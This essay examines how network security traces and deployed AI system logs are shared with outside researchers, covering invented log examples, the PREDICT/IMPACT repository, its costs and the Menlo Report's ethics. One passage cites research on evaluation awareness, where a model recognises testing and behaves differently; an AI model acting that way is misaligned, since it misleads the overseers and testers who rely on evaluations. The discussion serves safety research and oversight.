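# Sharing Network Security Data and AI System Logs with Outside Researchers

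## What network logs and AI logs record, and who can see them

Computer networks and AI services both produce records of their use, and researchers outside the organisations that hold those records often want to study them. In network security, the usual record is the network trace, a recording of traffic passing a point on a network. A trace contains either whole packets, the small units in which computers send data, or only their headers, which give each packet's origin, destination and handling instructions. The counterpart in AI is the AI system log, which stores a deployed system's prompts, replies, tool calls (steps in which a model operates other software), times, account data and safety flags.

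Security researchers have spent two decades working out terms of access for studying network traffic that belongs to someone else. Outside safety researchers now want the logs and incident records of deployed AI systems. Whether the same terms suit AI records depends partly on what each kind of record contains.

### A packet header

The record below is invented. A student's laptop on a university network contacts a cancer clinic's web server, and the university, which operates the network, records the packet.

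| Field and invented value | About the student | About the clinic | About the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: 14 October 2026, 02:14:07 | Online in the middle of the night | When its site has visitors | How busy its network is at that hour |
| Hardware (MAC) address: 00:00:5E:00:53:1F | One particular laptop, and perhaps its buyer | Nothing | Which devices it lets onto the network |
| Source IP address: 192.0.2.45 | Often a single user | Nothing | Its identity, from the opening digits |
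| Destination IP address: 198.51.100.20 | An interest in cancer care | Which server it uses | Which outside services its users reach |
| Ports: 51514 to 443 | Web use; a hint of the operating system | That it runs an encrypted web server | Which applications it lets through |
| Time to live: 128 | Probably a Windows machine | Nothing | That the recorder stands close to the laptop |
| Length: 1,420 bytes | Sending something, such as a form | With many records, what the server is for | Its traffic volume |

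The sensitive fact in these records is the contact itself. They contain nothing the student typed. *IP Flow Anonymization Support* (Boschi and Trammell, 2011), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which issues technical standards for the internet, describes the usual aim of anonymising such records as preventing anyone from asserting that one endpoint contacted another at a given time. It treats the IP address as the field best suited to identifying real people and organisations. The hardware address can lead to a serial number and then to a purchaser, if someone has the right outside database. Port numbers refer only to applications, but they help to classify machines and their users' behaviour. Attacks on anonymised data also use whole exchanges and the relationships between machines, so a field that looks harmless in one record can matter when many records are analysed together.

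### An AI agent log entry

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. In this second invented record, a building firm subscribes to an invoicing agent, which a software company operates using a model rented from a developer. A manager at the firm asks the agent to chase a late payment. Most of the fields follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a list of standard field names from an open-source project for software monitoring. The account details follow the event reference from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its own agents.

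| Field and invented value | About a person | About the building firm | About the agent's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation ID: 14 October 2026, 09:31:52; conv-7Q2 | When the manager works; the ID ties a whole session together | Its office hours | How busy its service is |
| Account: j.okafor@example.com; organisation 5521 | The manager's name | That it is a customer | Its customer list |
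| Agent and model: Invoice Helper 2.3 on Model A | Nothing | Which software it buys | Whose model it rents |
| System instructions: offer late payers up to 5% off; never threaten legal action | Nothing | How far it will bend on price | How it built the product, safeguards included |
| Prompt: "Chase Dana Reyes for the £1,840. We can't cover Friday's wages and I'm in hospital from Thursday." | The manager's health and Reyes's debt | That it is short of cash | What customers use the agent for |
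| Tool call: send_email, with Reyes's address and the message | How to reach Reyes, who never used the agent | Its customers and their terms | Which outside systems the agent can act on |
| Tool result: message sent | That Reyes received a demand | That it is pursuing the debt | Whether the agent's actions succeed |
| Approval: automatic, under a standing permission | That the manager did not check the message | How much it lets the agent do alone | Where it places human checks |
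| Tokens (fragments of words): 2,310 in, 164 out | Little | How heavily it uses the service | Its costs, and roughly how much hidden text it adds |
| Safety flag: none | Whether the operator suspects misuse | Whether its staff attract suspicion | What its filters catch and miss |

A prompt is free text, so an engineer can't list in advance what it may contain, as they can for the fixed fields of a packet header. In two sentences, the manager has put a medical fact, a firm's cash problem and a woman's debt into the log, and the woman has no account with anyone involved. OpenTelemetry's list includes a warning that input and output messages are likely to contain personal data.

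Partly for that reason, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software makers not to record instructions, prompts or replies by default. It recommends that live services handling sensitive data store this text separately, which allows separate access controls. The logs may therefore be split between two stores. A researcher who receives only the store without the text gets times, token counts and tool names, and cannot tell from them why the agent wrote to Reyes.

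Traces from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can link each prompt to the tool calls that followed, but by default they omit the prompt's text and the tools' content. Even when content logging is turned on, they don't include the output of tool calls that end in an error, and these are often the calls a safety researcher would most like to read. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also records whether the user approved each action, rejected it or had already given permission.

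Even the full text of a chat may not show what the user intends. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, describes a user who asks a chatbot for an e-mail demanding an unpaid sum. The user may be running a fraud or may only want help with an awkward conversation, and the chat log looks the same either way.

### Routine logs and incident data

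Systems keep routine logs whether or not anything goes wrong. Incident data are the records of a particular attack, failure or harmful event, including what led up to it and how people responded. Suppose the invoicing agent had sent its demand to Dana Reyes's employer by mistake. The incident data would include the log entry, the customer record that supplied the wrong address, Reyes's complaint and the software company's note of what it changed afterwards. Much incident data never enters a log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, lists system logs separately from user reports and complaints among the things auditors might need.

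In network security, incident data are often kept in tickets, the case files of the security operations centre that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built for one such centre and tested on real tickets, which contained network indicators, details of machines and the output of security tools. The researchers released no raw tickets, because publication could have exposed users, systems or the organisation's defences. Incident files also carry a risk that ordinary traffic data usually do not, because they may describe a weakness that nobody has repaired yet.

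Researchers need incident files to help explain how a failure happened. They also need routine logs to count how many times the same system did the same task without trouble, which incident files don't record.

### Why outsiders want real records

Many security researchers generate their own traffic in a laboratory, but artificial traffic can contain accidental clues. If every simulated attack has a time-to-live value that never occurs in the simulated normal traffic, a detector can score well by learning that value and then fail on a real network. Recordings of real traffic also become outdated. Attackers change their methods and ordinary users change their software, so a recording from five years ago may not resemble current attacks or current normal traffic. CAIDA's *The IMPACT Project*, a page from an internet measurement group at the University of California San Diego, asks for current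 data: samples of normal and malicious traffic, malicious software, and logs from machines that attackers have broken into.

For AI systems, the artificial substitute is testing before release, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Nicholas objects that such tests show what could happen but don't measure how often it happens in real use. After researchers found that chatbots gave wrong information about US elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Nicholas argues that without figures on how many people had been asking, nobody outside the company could tell whether the block had reduced misinformation or mainly made it harder for voters to inform themselves.

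A model may also behave differently under test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why a check shortly before release is not enough. The first is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The second is that serious risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and the third is that many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model. Apollo Research's business is testing models and it wants closer access to them, so it has a stake in the argument. The third reason still holds for anyone studying deployed systems, because a test of the model alone cannot show whether the monitoring around it works.

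*Beyond Simulations* (2026) used real conversations to look for cases that a safety system had missed. The researchers took 20,000 conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model judged each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. For the September half, the researchers compared those judgments with the flags from Ash's own safety classifier. When the model had raised a concern at least once and the classifier had raised none, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled disagreements. A log of safety flags alone would not have been enough, because missed cases have no flags. The sample covers only users who had agreed to share their data, and they may differ from other users.

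### Who holds the records

Internet providers hold recordings of traffic that crosses their links. Security firms hold alerts, malicious software and case files from many customers. Universities are unusual because they run large networks and also employ researchers who want to study them. CAIDA cites privacy, security, proprietary information and legal risk as the reasons few organisations release datasets.

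AI records are split among the companies in a supply chain. In the invoicing example, the model's developer receives the instructions and the prompt, because its computers run the model. The software company has those too, along with the account details and a record of what each tool did. Only the building firm is likely to have Reyes's answer. Who holds which records depends on the set-up. A business that uses Claude Code can send the agent's logs to its own storage. The security operations centre in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* ran its models locally, so no outside model company received its tickets.

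The developer of a consumer chatbot usually runs the application too, so it holds nearly all the data. Anthropic (2026), itself one of these developers, describes data on real use as "concentrated in a handful of labs" and says the public datasets lean towards casual conversation.

Even when outsiders cannot see logs, other people may read them. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

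Users have copies of their own records and can give them to researchers, sometimes for payment, a practice called data donation. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from people who had opted in through a commercial data provider and were compensated. Nicholas sees few privacy problems in donation but warns of a skewed sample, since people with the interest and skill to donate may not resemble other users.

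### Terms and positions

Three protective measures recur in the debate over access: de-identification, ethics review and query access. De-identification means removing or altering details so that records no longer point to a person or organisation. Re-identification reverses this, usually by linking the records to other information. An ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in US universities, is a committee that must approve research that may affect people. De-identification can affect this review. New York University's board, for example, exempted the Ash study because the researchers had recorded the data in a form that did not identify anyone. Under query access, the data holder keeps the data, runs the researcher's queries and returns only the results.

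Some of the main positions on access are compatible. For example, someone may want common ethical rules for every study and also prefer query access for conversations, or support a repository for packet headers but think prompts should stay closed.

| Position | What its supporters want | An example |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediary's repository | A body between holders and researchers catalogues sensitive datasets and releases them to approved applicants under written terms | PREDICT, later IMPACT, a US Department of Homeland Security project |
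| Common ethical rules | The same principles and outside review apply whoever holds the data | The Menlo Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on information technology |
| Query access | Researchers put questions to logs that stay with the company | Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three research groups |
| Access without company consent | The law, or users themselves, can open the records | The EU's Digital Services Act, for large online platforms; data donation |
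| Closed logs | Privacy or commercial interests outweigh the value of outside study | A company that publishes only its own analyses |

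## The case for a shared repository run by an intermediary

Outside researchers have often obtained network data through personal contacts. For example, a doctoral student takes a temporary job at a security company and works on its records there, or a university group negotiates a one-time agreement with an internet provider. The drawback, according to *Valuing Cybersecurity Research Datasets* (Moore, Kenneally and colleagues, 2019), is that somebody has to set up each arrangement from scratch and nobody outside the project can use the data afterwards. Supporters of a shared repository want to replace these private arrangements with one catalogue, standard contracts and a broker who works for neither side.

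The best argument for a shared repository is that it makes research easier to verify. In *Workshop on Overcoming Measurement Barriers to Internet Research (WOMBIR 2021) Final Report*, claffy, Clark and colleagues explain that when a company gives one group access to its data, an employee of the company is often an author of the resulting paper. That raises doubts about the paper's objectivity, and other researchers can't settle them because they can't get the data. With a repository, a second team can apply for the same records on the same terms and repeat the analysis.

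A repository would also help people who have no contacts in the industry, especially if the broker judged every application by the same rules. Large technology companies can study attackers using records from their own users and systems, while universities and small security firms often have no comparable data. Moore and colleagues argue that wider access would let more of them test their ideas and compete.

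Companies would benefit too. Their lawyers would read one contract instead of a new one for each applicant, and the broker would check who the applicants were. claffy and colleagues add that a neutral body could combine records from several companies. Each company sees its own part of the internet much better than its competitors' parts, so the combined records might be useful even to the companies that supplied them.

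### How often researchers share their own data

There would be less need for a broker if researchers routinely published the data they collected. *Cybersecurity Research Datasets* (Zheng, Robbins and colleagues, 2018) examined 965 papers published by security conferences and workshops between 2012 and 2016. About three quarters of the existing datasets the papers used were public, but only 20% of the datasets that researchers created themselves were public, and that share stayed flat over the period.

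That last figure is 20% in the published abstract, 18% in the slides from the conference talk, and 15% as cited by Moore and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study. Further figures in Dark Reading's *Better Cybersecurity Research Requires More Data Sharing* fit 20% well but not 15%, although they count papers and the abstract counts datasets. Of the 965 papers, 55% used data, and 56% of those created a dataset, which makes about 31% of all the papers. Only 6% of all the papers both created data and shared them. Six divided by 31 is a little under 20%, and rounding could move the result to anywhere between 17.5% and 21.5%.

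Zheng and colleagues counted a dataset as public only if the paper explicitly said so, which means that data an author would have sent to anyone who asked counted as private. Leaving availability unstated still seems to be common. The Florida Institute for Cybersecurity Research's *Unlocking the Potential of Data Reuse for Computer Security Researchers* (2025) describes a study of 948 papers from the previous five years that had each produced a dataset. Almost 60% of the computer security papers had no statement about whether others could get the data.

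Researchers who keep their data private may be acting against their own interest. In the 2018 study, papers with published data received 14.2 citations a year, against 9.3 for papers whose researchers created data and kept them private. Zheng and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that sharing causes the extra citations. The prospect of more citations also gives companies no reason to share, since they have no academic careers to advance.

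### One request to PREDICT

The US Department of Homeland Security launched the Protected Repository for the Defense of Infrastructure Against Cyber Threats (PREDICT) in 2006, when the most widely used data for testing intrusion detectors dated from 1998. The following request is invented, but its steps follow the department's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Protected Repository for the Defense of Infrastructure* (2008), which reviewed how the project handled personal information. A doctoral student needs real packet headers to test a program they have written to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding.

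1. A large organisation, the data provider, already records packet headers for its own security work. It signs a memorandum of agreement (MOA), a contract that fixes how others may use the data, with PREDICT's coordinating centre. It replaces the IP addresses as the contract requires and certifies that it may lawfully release the records. It can add conditions of its own, such as limits on publication. The Department reviews the privacy risks and approves the dataset.
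2. A data host stores the records. The provider can do this itself or leave it to another organisation that the Department pays.
3. The coordinating centre, a non-profit contractor, adds a description of the dataset to its catalogue. It never holds the data.
4. The student opens an account, for which the university has to vouch, and searches the catalogue. The application describes the project and names everyone who will see the data.
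5. An application review board decides. The coordinating centre chairs it, and the other members represent the provider, the host and the field of cybersecurity. If the board refuses, it records its reasons, and the refusal does not count against the student's later requests.
6. The application also serves as the student's own MOA. It forbids any other use of the data, requires safeguards such as locked storage, and obliges the student to report any improper disclosure. The provider's conditions become part of it. If the student moves to another university, the right to use the data ends and the student has to apply again.
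7. The student downloads the headers from the host to the university's computers and runs the test.
8. Before giving a talk or submitting a paper, the student sends it to a publication review board, made up of the coordinating centre's staff, the provider and the host. The board checks that readers could not work out the identity of any person or institution, and that the student has kept to the terms.
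9. When the project ends, the student destroys every copy and signs a certificate to confirm it.

If the student breaks the contract, the coordinating centre can cancel it, demand the data back and ask a court to stop any further disclosure.

The Department paid for this system and decided which datasets entered it, but only the hosts and approved researchers could see the data, not the Department or the coordinating centre. This safeguard mattered because the Department also contains law enforcement agencies, and providers might reasonably have refused to share their users' traffic if those agencies could see it. The same concern would arise if a government paid for a repository of AI conversations.

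But a broker who can't open the data can't check that identifying details have been removed. PREDICT relied on the provider's certificate that it had removed them, backed by periodic compliance checks. The provider also sat on both boards, so it had a say in who studied its data and what they published.

### What PREDICT's catalogue contained

PREDICT excluded the content of communications, such as the text of e-mails and web pages. Its first catalogue contained packet headers, firewall logs, maps of the connections between networks, and statistics on the quality of internet phone calls. It also had traffic sent to unused addresses, most of which comes from scanners and worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). The closest thing to content was a set of shortened packets from one such worm, which held only copies of the worm. PREDICT was later renamed IMPACT, and under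 that name it also listed data on spam, which is bulk e-mail rather than private correspondence.

Leaving out content made de-identification much simpler. The main task was replacing IP addresses, which are in a known place in every header, so a program could do it without anyone reading the records. Attacks on anonymised traces can sometimes undo the replacement. Leaving out content from the records of the invoicing agent in the previous section would delete the prompt, the system instructions and the e-mail to Dana Reyes.

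PREDICT's first phase also lacked data from companies that provide communications services to the public. These companies have the most customer traffic, and their position most resembles that of a large AI developer today. PREDICT was designed to include internet providers of every size, but its first datasets came from academic institutions and other private organisations.

Some newer projects do offer content. *Community Datasets* (Mirkovic, Heidemann and colleagues, 2026) describes one that collects records from two academic networks in the United States. The project can supply short bursts of packets that may include their content, and it also lets researchers use raw data on site. These conditions are much more restrictive than downloading a file to a university computer.

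### IMPACT's simpler rules

The Department renamed the project the Information Marketplace for Policy and Analysis of Cyber-risk & Trust (IMPACT) at the end of 2015, according to *IMPACT*, a page by CAIDA, one of the project's main data providers. PREDICT's 2008 rules had sent every request through the same review, but IMPACT's user guide, *Account Requests*, sets out three classes of data. Each provider chose the class for its own data.

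| Class | Agreement | Who approves the request | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Terms of use that the researcher accepts online with a click | The coordinating centre, after a brief check | Up to 24 hours |
| Quasi-restricted | The same click-through terms | The provider and the coordinating centre | Depends on the provider |
| Restricted | A signed MOA, with any special conditions from the provider | The provider and the coordinating centre | About a week after the researcher returns the MOA |

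IMPACT also required fewer contracts. Under PREDICT, a provider could require a second agreement directly with the researcher. IMPACT's researchers signed an MOA only with the coordinating centre, and that MOA covered any further requests for restricted data over the next 12 months. Access to a dataset lasted 12 months, could be extended, and still ended with a certificate of disposal.

Researchers in the United States, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom could apply. In each country outside the United States, an approval coordinator vetted local applicants using the same procedure as the American centre. Accounts and data were free.

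### Who used the data

Moore and colleagues report that 14 providers offered 209 datasets through the programme from 2006 to the end of September 2018, and that researchers made 2,276 requests for them, with repeated requests for the same kind of data counted as one. Kenneally (2018), who managed the programme, reported more than 3,500 datasets supplied by April 2017 and more than 300 known papers and reports. Most applicants wanted to analyse the data for its own sake, or to develop or evaluate technology. About 6% wanted to defend their own organisation's systems.

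Moore and colleagues tested whether stricter terms discourage requests, using a linear regression, which estimates how each feature of a dataset affects the number of requests when the other features stay the same. They used 196 datasets and the requests made from 2016 onwards. In their fullest model, a restricted dataset drew about 2.5 fewer requests than an unrestricted one, a difference that could easily be chance. It had about 5.3 fewer approved requests, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Researchers apparently kept asking for restricted data, but fewer of them got it, perhaps because providers turned them down or because they gave up on the contract.

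Quasi-restricted datasets drew about 3.5 more requests than unrestricted ones, although the evidence is weak. Moore and colleagues suggest that providers put more conditions on their most attractive data. If so, a provider can't use the regression to predict what would happen if it relaxed its terms.

The age of the data made a clearer difference. A dataset that its provider kept updating received 6.6 more requests than a fixed one, and each year of age reduced requests by nearly one. A repository therefore needs a steady income so that it can keep collecting new records.

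In the summer of 2018 the Department e-mailed everyone whose request it had approved, and 114 replied. Of these, 60.4% had used the data they asked for. Among those who had, 90.8% used it for the purpose they originally gave, and 72% said they would not have collected the data themselves if IMPACT hadn't supplied it. People who made good use of a dataset were probably more likely to answer, so the real rate of use may be lower. Even so, the 72% is good evidence that free access made some research possible, and it fits the view that a repository matters most to researchers who have no other source.

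### What the data were worth

Moore and colleagues valued the shared data at $663 million by assuming that every request saved the applicant the full median annual cost of supplying data. Eight providers had reported this cost, and the median was $291,575. Only $18,250 of that was for equipment, and the rest was for staff and management. The survey results allow a stricter estimate of the data's value.

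| Requests counted | Number | Value at $291,575 each |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 2,276 | $664 million |
| Only the 60.4% that led to use | About 1,375 | $401 million |
| Of those, only the 28% from people who would otherwise have collected the data | About 385 | $112 million |

Moore and colleagues make the first of these corrections in a chart of value over time, but not in their headline figure. The second follows from their definition of value as a cost avoided, because someone who would never have collected the data has avoided no cost.

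Even $112 million probably overstates the savings. It still includes requests that IMPACT did not approve, because the 2,276 figure counts all requests, while the survey went only to successful applicants. The $291,575 figure is the median amount a provider spent in a year on everything it supplied, and a researcher who needed one dataset for one paper could often have spent less. Few providers spent close to the median, since about half spent around $100,000 and the other half around $600,000.

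On the other hand, the calculation includes no value for the work of the 72%, which may be the most important thing the programme paid for. Nobody has estimated what that work is worth. Kenneally co-wrote the study and the Department paid for the research, so both had some reason to prefer a large number.

The cost per request, a more useful figure for anyone planning a repository, ranged from $1,567 to $13,394 for the four largest providers, and the expensive datasets were hardly more popular than the cheap ones. Funding all 14 providers at once at the median amount would have cost about $4 million a year, excluding the coordinating centre. Nextgov's *DHS Contract Aims To Make Sharing Cyber Threat Data Easier Than Ever* (2018) reported a $750,000 contract just to improve the search functions of the centre's catalogue.

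### How the funding ended

News of that contract came out in January 2018. By October, IMPACT had posted a notice on its home page that the programme would close in December for lack of funding and that permission to use existing data would expire. Murphy (2018), who worked for the contractor Parsons, passed this on to a mailing list for network operators and asked what would happen to a dataset that a conference speaker had just recommended.

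IMPACT continued past that December. CAIDA's agreement to supply it with data ran until September 2019 and was then extended, without additional funding, to 31 August 2020. In its 2020 annual report, CAIDA said that all its research infrastructure projects funded by the Department had ended that year, and that it had sought more sustainable support but not yet found it. The Department does not appear to have announced when funding for the whole programme stopped, so the last firm date is August 2020, which applies only to CAIDA.

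In September 2026, IMPACT's website was still online. It had an invitation for researchers to open an account and listed a company, Blackfire Technology, as IMPACT's administrator, but it is unclear whether anyone still processes requests. The site offers the programme's contract templates and governance documents for reuse, which might save the founders of an AI repository a good deal of legal work.

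The uncertainty matters because researchers could get some data only through IMPACT. CAIDA had stopped handling applications for certain datasets and sent all applicants there. A single catalogue is convenient, but if it closes, it can cut off access to many datasets at once. claffy and colleagues see a wider problem in how governments fund research. Grants usually last about three years, but internet measurements become more valuable the longer they continue.

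IMPACT now has a smaller successor, COMUNDA, a portal funded by the US National Science Foundation that also acts as an intermediary. Mirkovic and colleagues describe it as similar to IMPACT with "lower friction". Researchers can log in with a university, GitHub or Google account and sign a provider's data use agreement online. Providers keep the data and decide on each request, but they can let COMUNDA's staff handle the processing. After about a year, the live portal had around 100 users, compared with the thousands that Moore and colleagues credited to IMPACT.

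### A repository for AI logs

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies would disclose, in tiers, their telemetry (the data that software records about its own operation and use). It bases the proposal on a survey of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. The survey compared the research output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities.

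Over time, the companies' papers dealt more with work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and less with problems that appear in use, such as bias. There was little research on several risky areas, including health care, finance and features that may make a chatbot addictive. The study concludes that outside researchers need more access to data on deployed systems.

A count of papers can show that a subject is neglected, but not why. Researchers may lack data, or other work may bring them more money and prestige. A company may also study its own logs without publishing the results, so the count misses that work. The case for access would be stronger with evidence like that from IMPACT's survey, from researchers who could say which studies they had dropped for lack of records.

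The invoicing agent's records could be divided into tiers roughly like IMPACT's three classes. Anyone with an account might download monthly counts of tool calls and safety flags after accepting the terms online. Records of single sessions, with times, tool names and approvals but no text, might need the operator's consent. The manager's prompt, which mentions a hospital stay and Dana Reyes's debt, would be available only under a signed contract, if at all, although only the text would show why the agent wrote to Reyes. PREDICT and IMPACT are useful precedents for the first two kinds of record, but they offer little guidance on the third because PREDICT had promised to leave out private messages.

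The repository would need funding. PREDICT and IMPACT could attract data providers with money because many of those providers were research groups that needed grants. A few hundred thousand dollars a year would mean little to a large AI developer and wouldn't make up for the risk of exposing a trade secret or a customer's conversations. Government money could still cover the broker, the host and the smaller providers. If the developers paid for everything themselves, the repository would last only as long as they wanted it to. The cost is hard to predict from IMPACT's figures because removing names from free text takes more work than replacing addresses in a header.

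Choosing a host for AI conversation logs is harder than it was for packet headers. A central store of conversations from several companies would be an obvious target for thieves, and companies might refuse to send their logs there. PREDICT avoided this danger by allowing providers to host their own data. But its researchers then downloaded copies, and a certificate of destruction is weak protection for thousands of people's medical questions. COMUNDA's developers are adding passwords that expire automatically, which limit new downloads but don't protect copies that have already been downloaded.

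Mirkovic, Hayne and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Datasets*, suggest two further protections. Researchers would earn access to more sensitive data through a record of responsible use, and the provider would give each of them a slightly different copy so that it could trace a leak to its source. The first idea would suit AI logs if newcomers had some way to start. The second helps only after data has leaked, though it might deter carelessness. A company could also refuse downloads and let outsiders run their analyses on its own machines, as the security company Symantec did with antivirus records in its WINE programme.

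A broker for AI logs would need more power than PREDICT's had. In most of the network research, the providers and the researchers shared an opponent, the attacker, so a provider had little reason to hide evidence of a worm. But a safety researcher may be looking for faults in the developer's own product. The developer would choose which logs to contribute, and a broker who never saw the full set couldn't tell whether the worst conversations were missing. The broker could draw the sample itself, or send an auditor to check how the developer had drawn it. Either way, someone outside the company would have to see some of the logs, whereas PREDICT's coordinating centre never saw the data.

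PREDICT's publication rule, which prohibited findings that might reveal which institution the data came from, would also cause problems for an AI repository. A paper about denial-of-service attacks loses little by omitting the institution, but a paper about an AI agent that sends demands to the wrong people is much less useful if nobody may know whose agent it was. Under PREDICT's rules, the developer would also sit on the board that reviewed the paper. An AI repository could still check papers for personal details, but assign the check to people with no stake in the results. The developer could have a fixed period to point out errors or an unrepaired weakness, but no vote on whether the paper is published.

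## The case for common ethical rules and outside review

The student in the previous section had to sign a contract to get packet headers from PREDICT, and the organisation that recorded the headers had to sign one too. The people whose traffic was recorded signed nothing, and most of them would never learn of the study. Supporters of common ethical rules accept that contracts are useful for setting what a researcher may do with a dataset, but two parties can agree to something that harms a third. So supporters also want shared principles for deciding whether a study is ethical, applied by reviewers with no stake in it. The need is greatest when researchers can't ask the people in the data for permission.

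*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, sets out the best-known ethical principles in network security. They build on the Belmont Report of 1979, whose principles underlie US rules for medical and behavioural research.

### The four principles

| Principle | In the Belmont Report | What the Menlo Report adds | What researchers do |
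|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | People choose whether to take part, and those who can't decide for themselves get extra protection | Concern for people who are not the target of a study but whom it affects, including through their computers and data | Work out who is affected; obtain informed consent or ask a board to waive it |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh probable harms against probable benefits | Harm to systems that people rely on, and plans for when something goes wrong | List risks and benefits for each group; reduce the risks; decide in advance whom to notify |
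| Justice | Choose subjects fairly, and share burdens and benefits fairly | The question of who gains and who loses when researchers publish a security weakness | Avoid picking or leaving out groups for reasons unrelated to the research |
| Respect for law and public interest | Implied by beneficence | A separate principle | Check laws and contracts; be open about methods and results; answer for the consequences |

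Informed consent requires clear notice of the purpose and risks, language that people can understand, and a free choice. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues add limits that are directly relevant to AI logs. Consent to one use of data does not cover a different use, and one person's consent does not cover other members of a group. Researchers also must not obtain consent by promising better service or threatening worse service.

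Beneficence allows research to carry some risk. Someone who studies live malicious software, for example, might accidentally infect other people's computers despite several layers of protection. A review board should compare that danger with the infections and crashes people already face online, and with the benefit to society of understanding the software. It should not count benefits to the researcher's career.

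The fourth principle exists because a single study of internet traffic may fall under many laws, some of which conflict. It also covers openness, which lets outsiders check researchers when nobody can identify everyone the research affects.

### People harmed through their machines

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule requires ethics boards to review federally funded research on human subjects. It defines a human subject as a living person from whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. Many network researchers concluded that they had no human subjects because they were studying machines. A Menlo Report author later replied that a medical researcher could just as well claim to be working only with blood samples.

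Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues proposed a different test, which is whether the research could harm people. A researcher who experiments on an infected home computer may never find out who owns it, but the owner can still lose access to it. The same applies to a medical implant or the controls of a power station.

This test is useful for AI logs, which often describe people who never used the system. In the invoicing example, a researcher might study only how the agent handles permissions, but Dana Reyes would still be at risk if the log leaked, because it records her debt.

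### How the Menlo Report was made

In *Ethics governance development*, Finn and Shilton (2023) reconstructed the report's history from documents and from interviews with 11 of its 15 listed participants. Work on the report began in 2009, in workshops held alongside PREDICT's regular meetings. PREDICT's researchers were collecting and sharing sensitive data themselves, and several recent disputes had worried them.

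In 2007, researchers showed how to undo part of the anonymisation in a set of network traces that another group had shared in good faith. Mark Allman and Vern Paxson, two of the researchers behind the original data, responded with a paper on the etiquette of using shared data. They warned internet providers that, however careful they are, "they are releasing more information than they think". They also argued that what to release, how to obscure it and who should receive it are policy decisions that technology can't settle. In the same year, legal scholars warned that some common ways of collecting traffic might break US wiretapping law.

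Linking the workshops to PREDICT made them cheap and easy to attend, but it narrowed the group. One participant remembered about 50 people at the early workshops, 40 of them computer scientists. The organisers approached scholars in fields related to ethics, but none volunteered. No social scientists or representatives of the public took part, and neither did the researchers whose studies had caused the disputes. Finn and Shilton think these absences may help explain why the group adapted the Belmont Report instead of considering other approaches. Rules for chatbot logs could have the same weakness if only developers and safety researchers write them.

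The Department published a draft in December 2011. Its *Submission for Review and comment* (2011) gave the public 60 days to respond, and it received 16 comments. In its *Response to Comments Received for "The Menlo Report"* (2012), the Department reported objections to the treatment of consent and to the use of review boards that had developed in medicine and behavioural science. It replied that the report was not official policy and was never meant to define a means of enforcement. It also declined to take a position on what researchers should do when law and ethics conflict.

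The Department promised to replace the term "proxy", for someone who could consent for others, with the Common Rule's term, "legally authorized representative". The August 2012 version uses that term, but one passage still describes network operators as possible "proxies for consent" for their customers. This would be a risky precedent for AI, because a developer deciding for its users may consent because it wants the study for its own reasons, or refuse because it fears the findings.

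Publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, could have been the first step towards a binding rule. The Department never completed the process, and one author who later worked there called it "a heavy lift". None of the agencies that fund computer science formally adopted the Menlo Report. Some of its authors regretted this, while others had never wanted regulation. In October 2013 the group published a Companion, which applies the report's principles to 20 controversial cases and gives researchers questions to ask about their own work. The Department has since archived the report without replacing it, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*.

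### Encore and the Linux patches

Two later studies show how research can pass an ethics board and still cause an outcry. The first, *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015), measured internet censorship using a line of code that website owners could add to their pages. When someone opened such a page, their browser invisibly tried to fetch a file from another site that a government might be blocking and reported to the researchers whether the attempt had worked.

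The method was useful because few people in heavily censored countries install measurement software. Narayanan and Zevenbergen (2015) report in *No Encore for Encore?* that it collected results from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries, including more than 100 measurements from Iran. But a censor's records might show that a visitor had tried to open a banned site, and the visitor would not know about the request or be able to explain it.

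The researchers had consulted their universities' boards, which did not flag the work as unethical. SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, accepted the paper in 2015 but printed a statement above it refusing to endorse the experiments. The conference's committee wanted future guidelines to rule out any experiment that exposes users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without their informed consent. It also believed that most people living under censorship would have refused to take part. If that is right, the difficulty of asking users did not justify proceeding without their consent, since researchers had good reason to expect a refusal.

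Narayanan and Zevenbergen analysed the case using principles from the Menlo Report. They judged the benefits significant and thought the researchers could reduce the potential harms, but also thought the project could have been more open with users. They found the Menlo Report's first step, identifying everyone with a stake in the study, impractical in this case because nobody can examine the circumstances of each web user in 170 countries.

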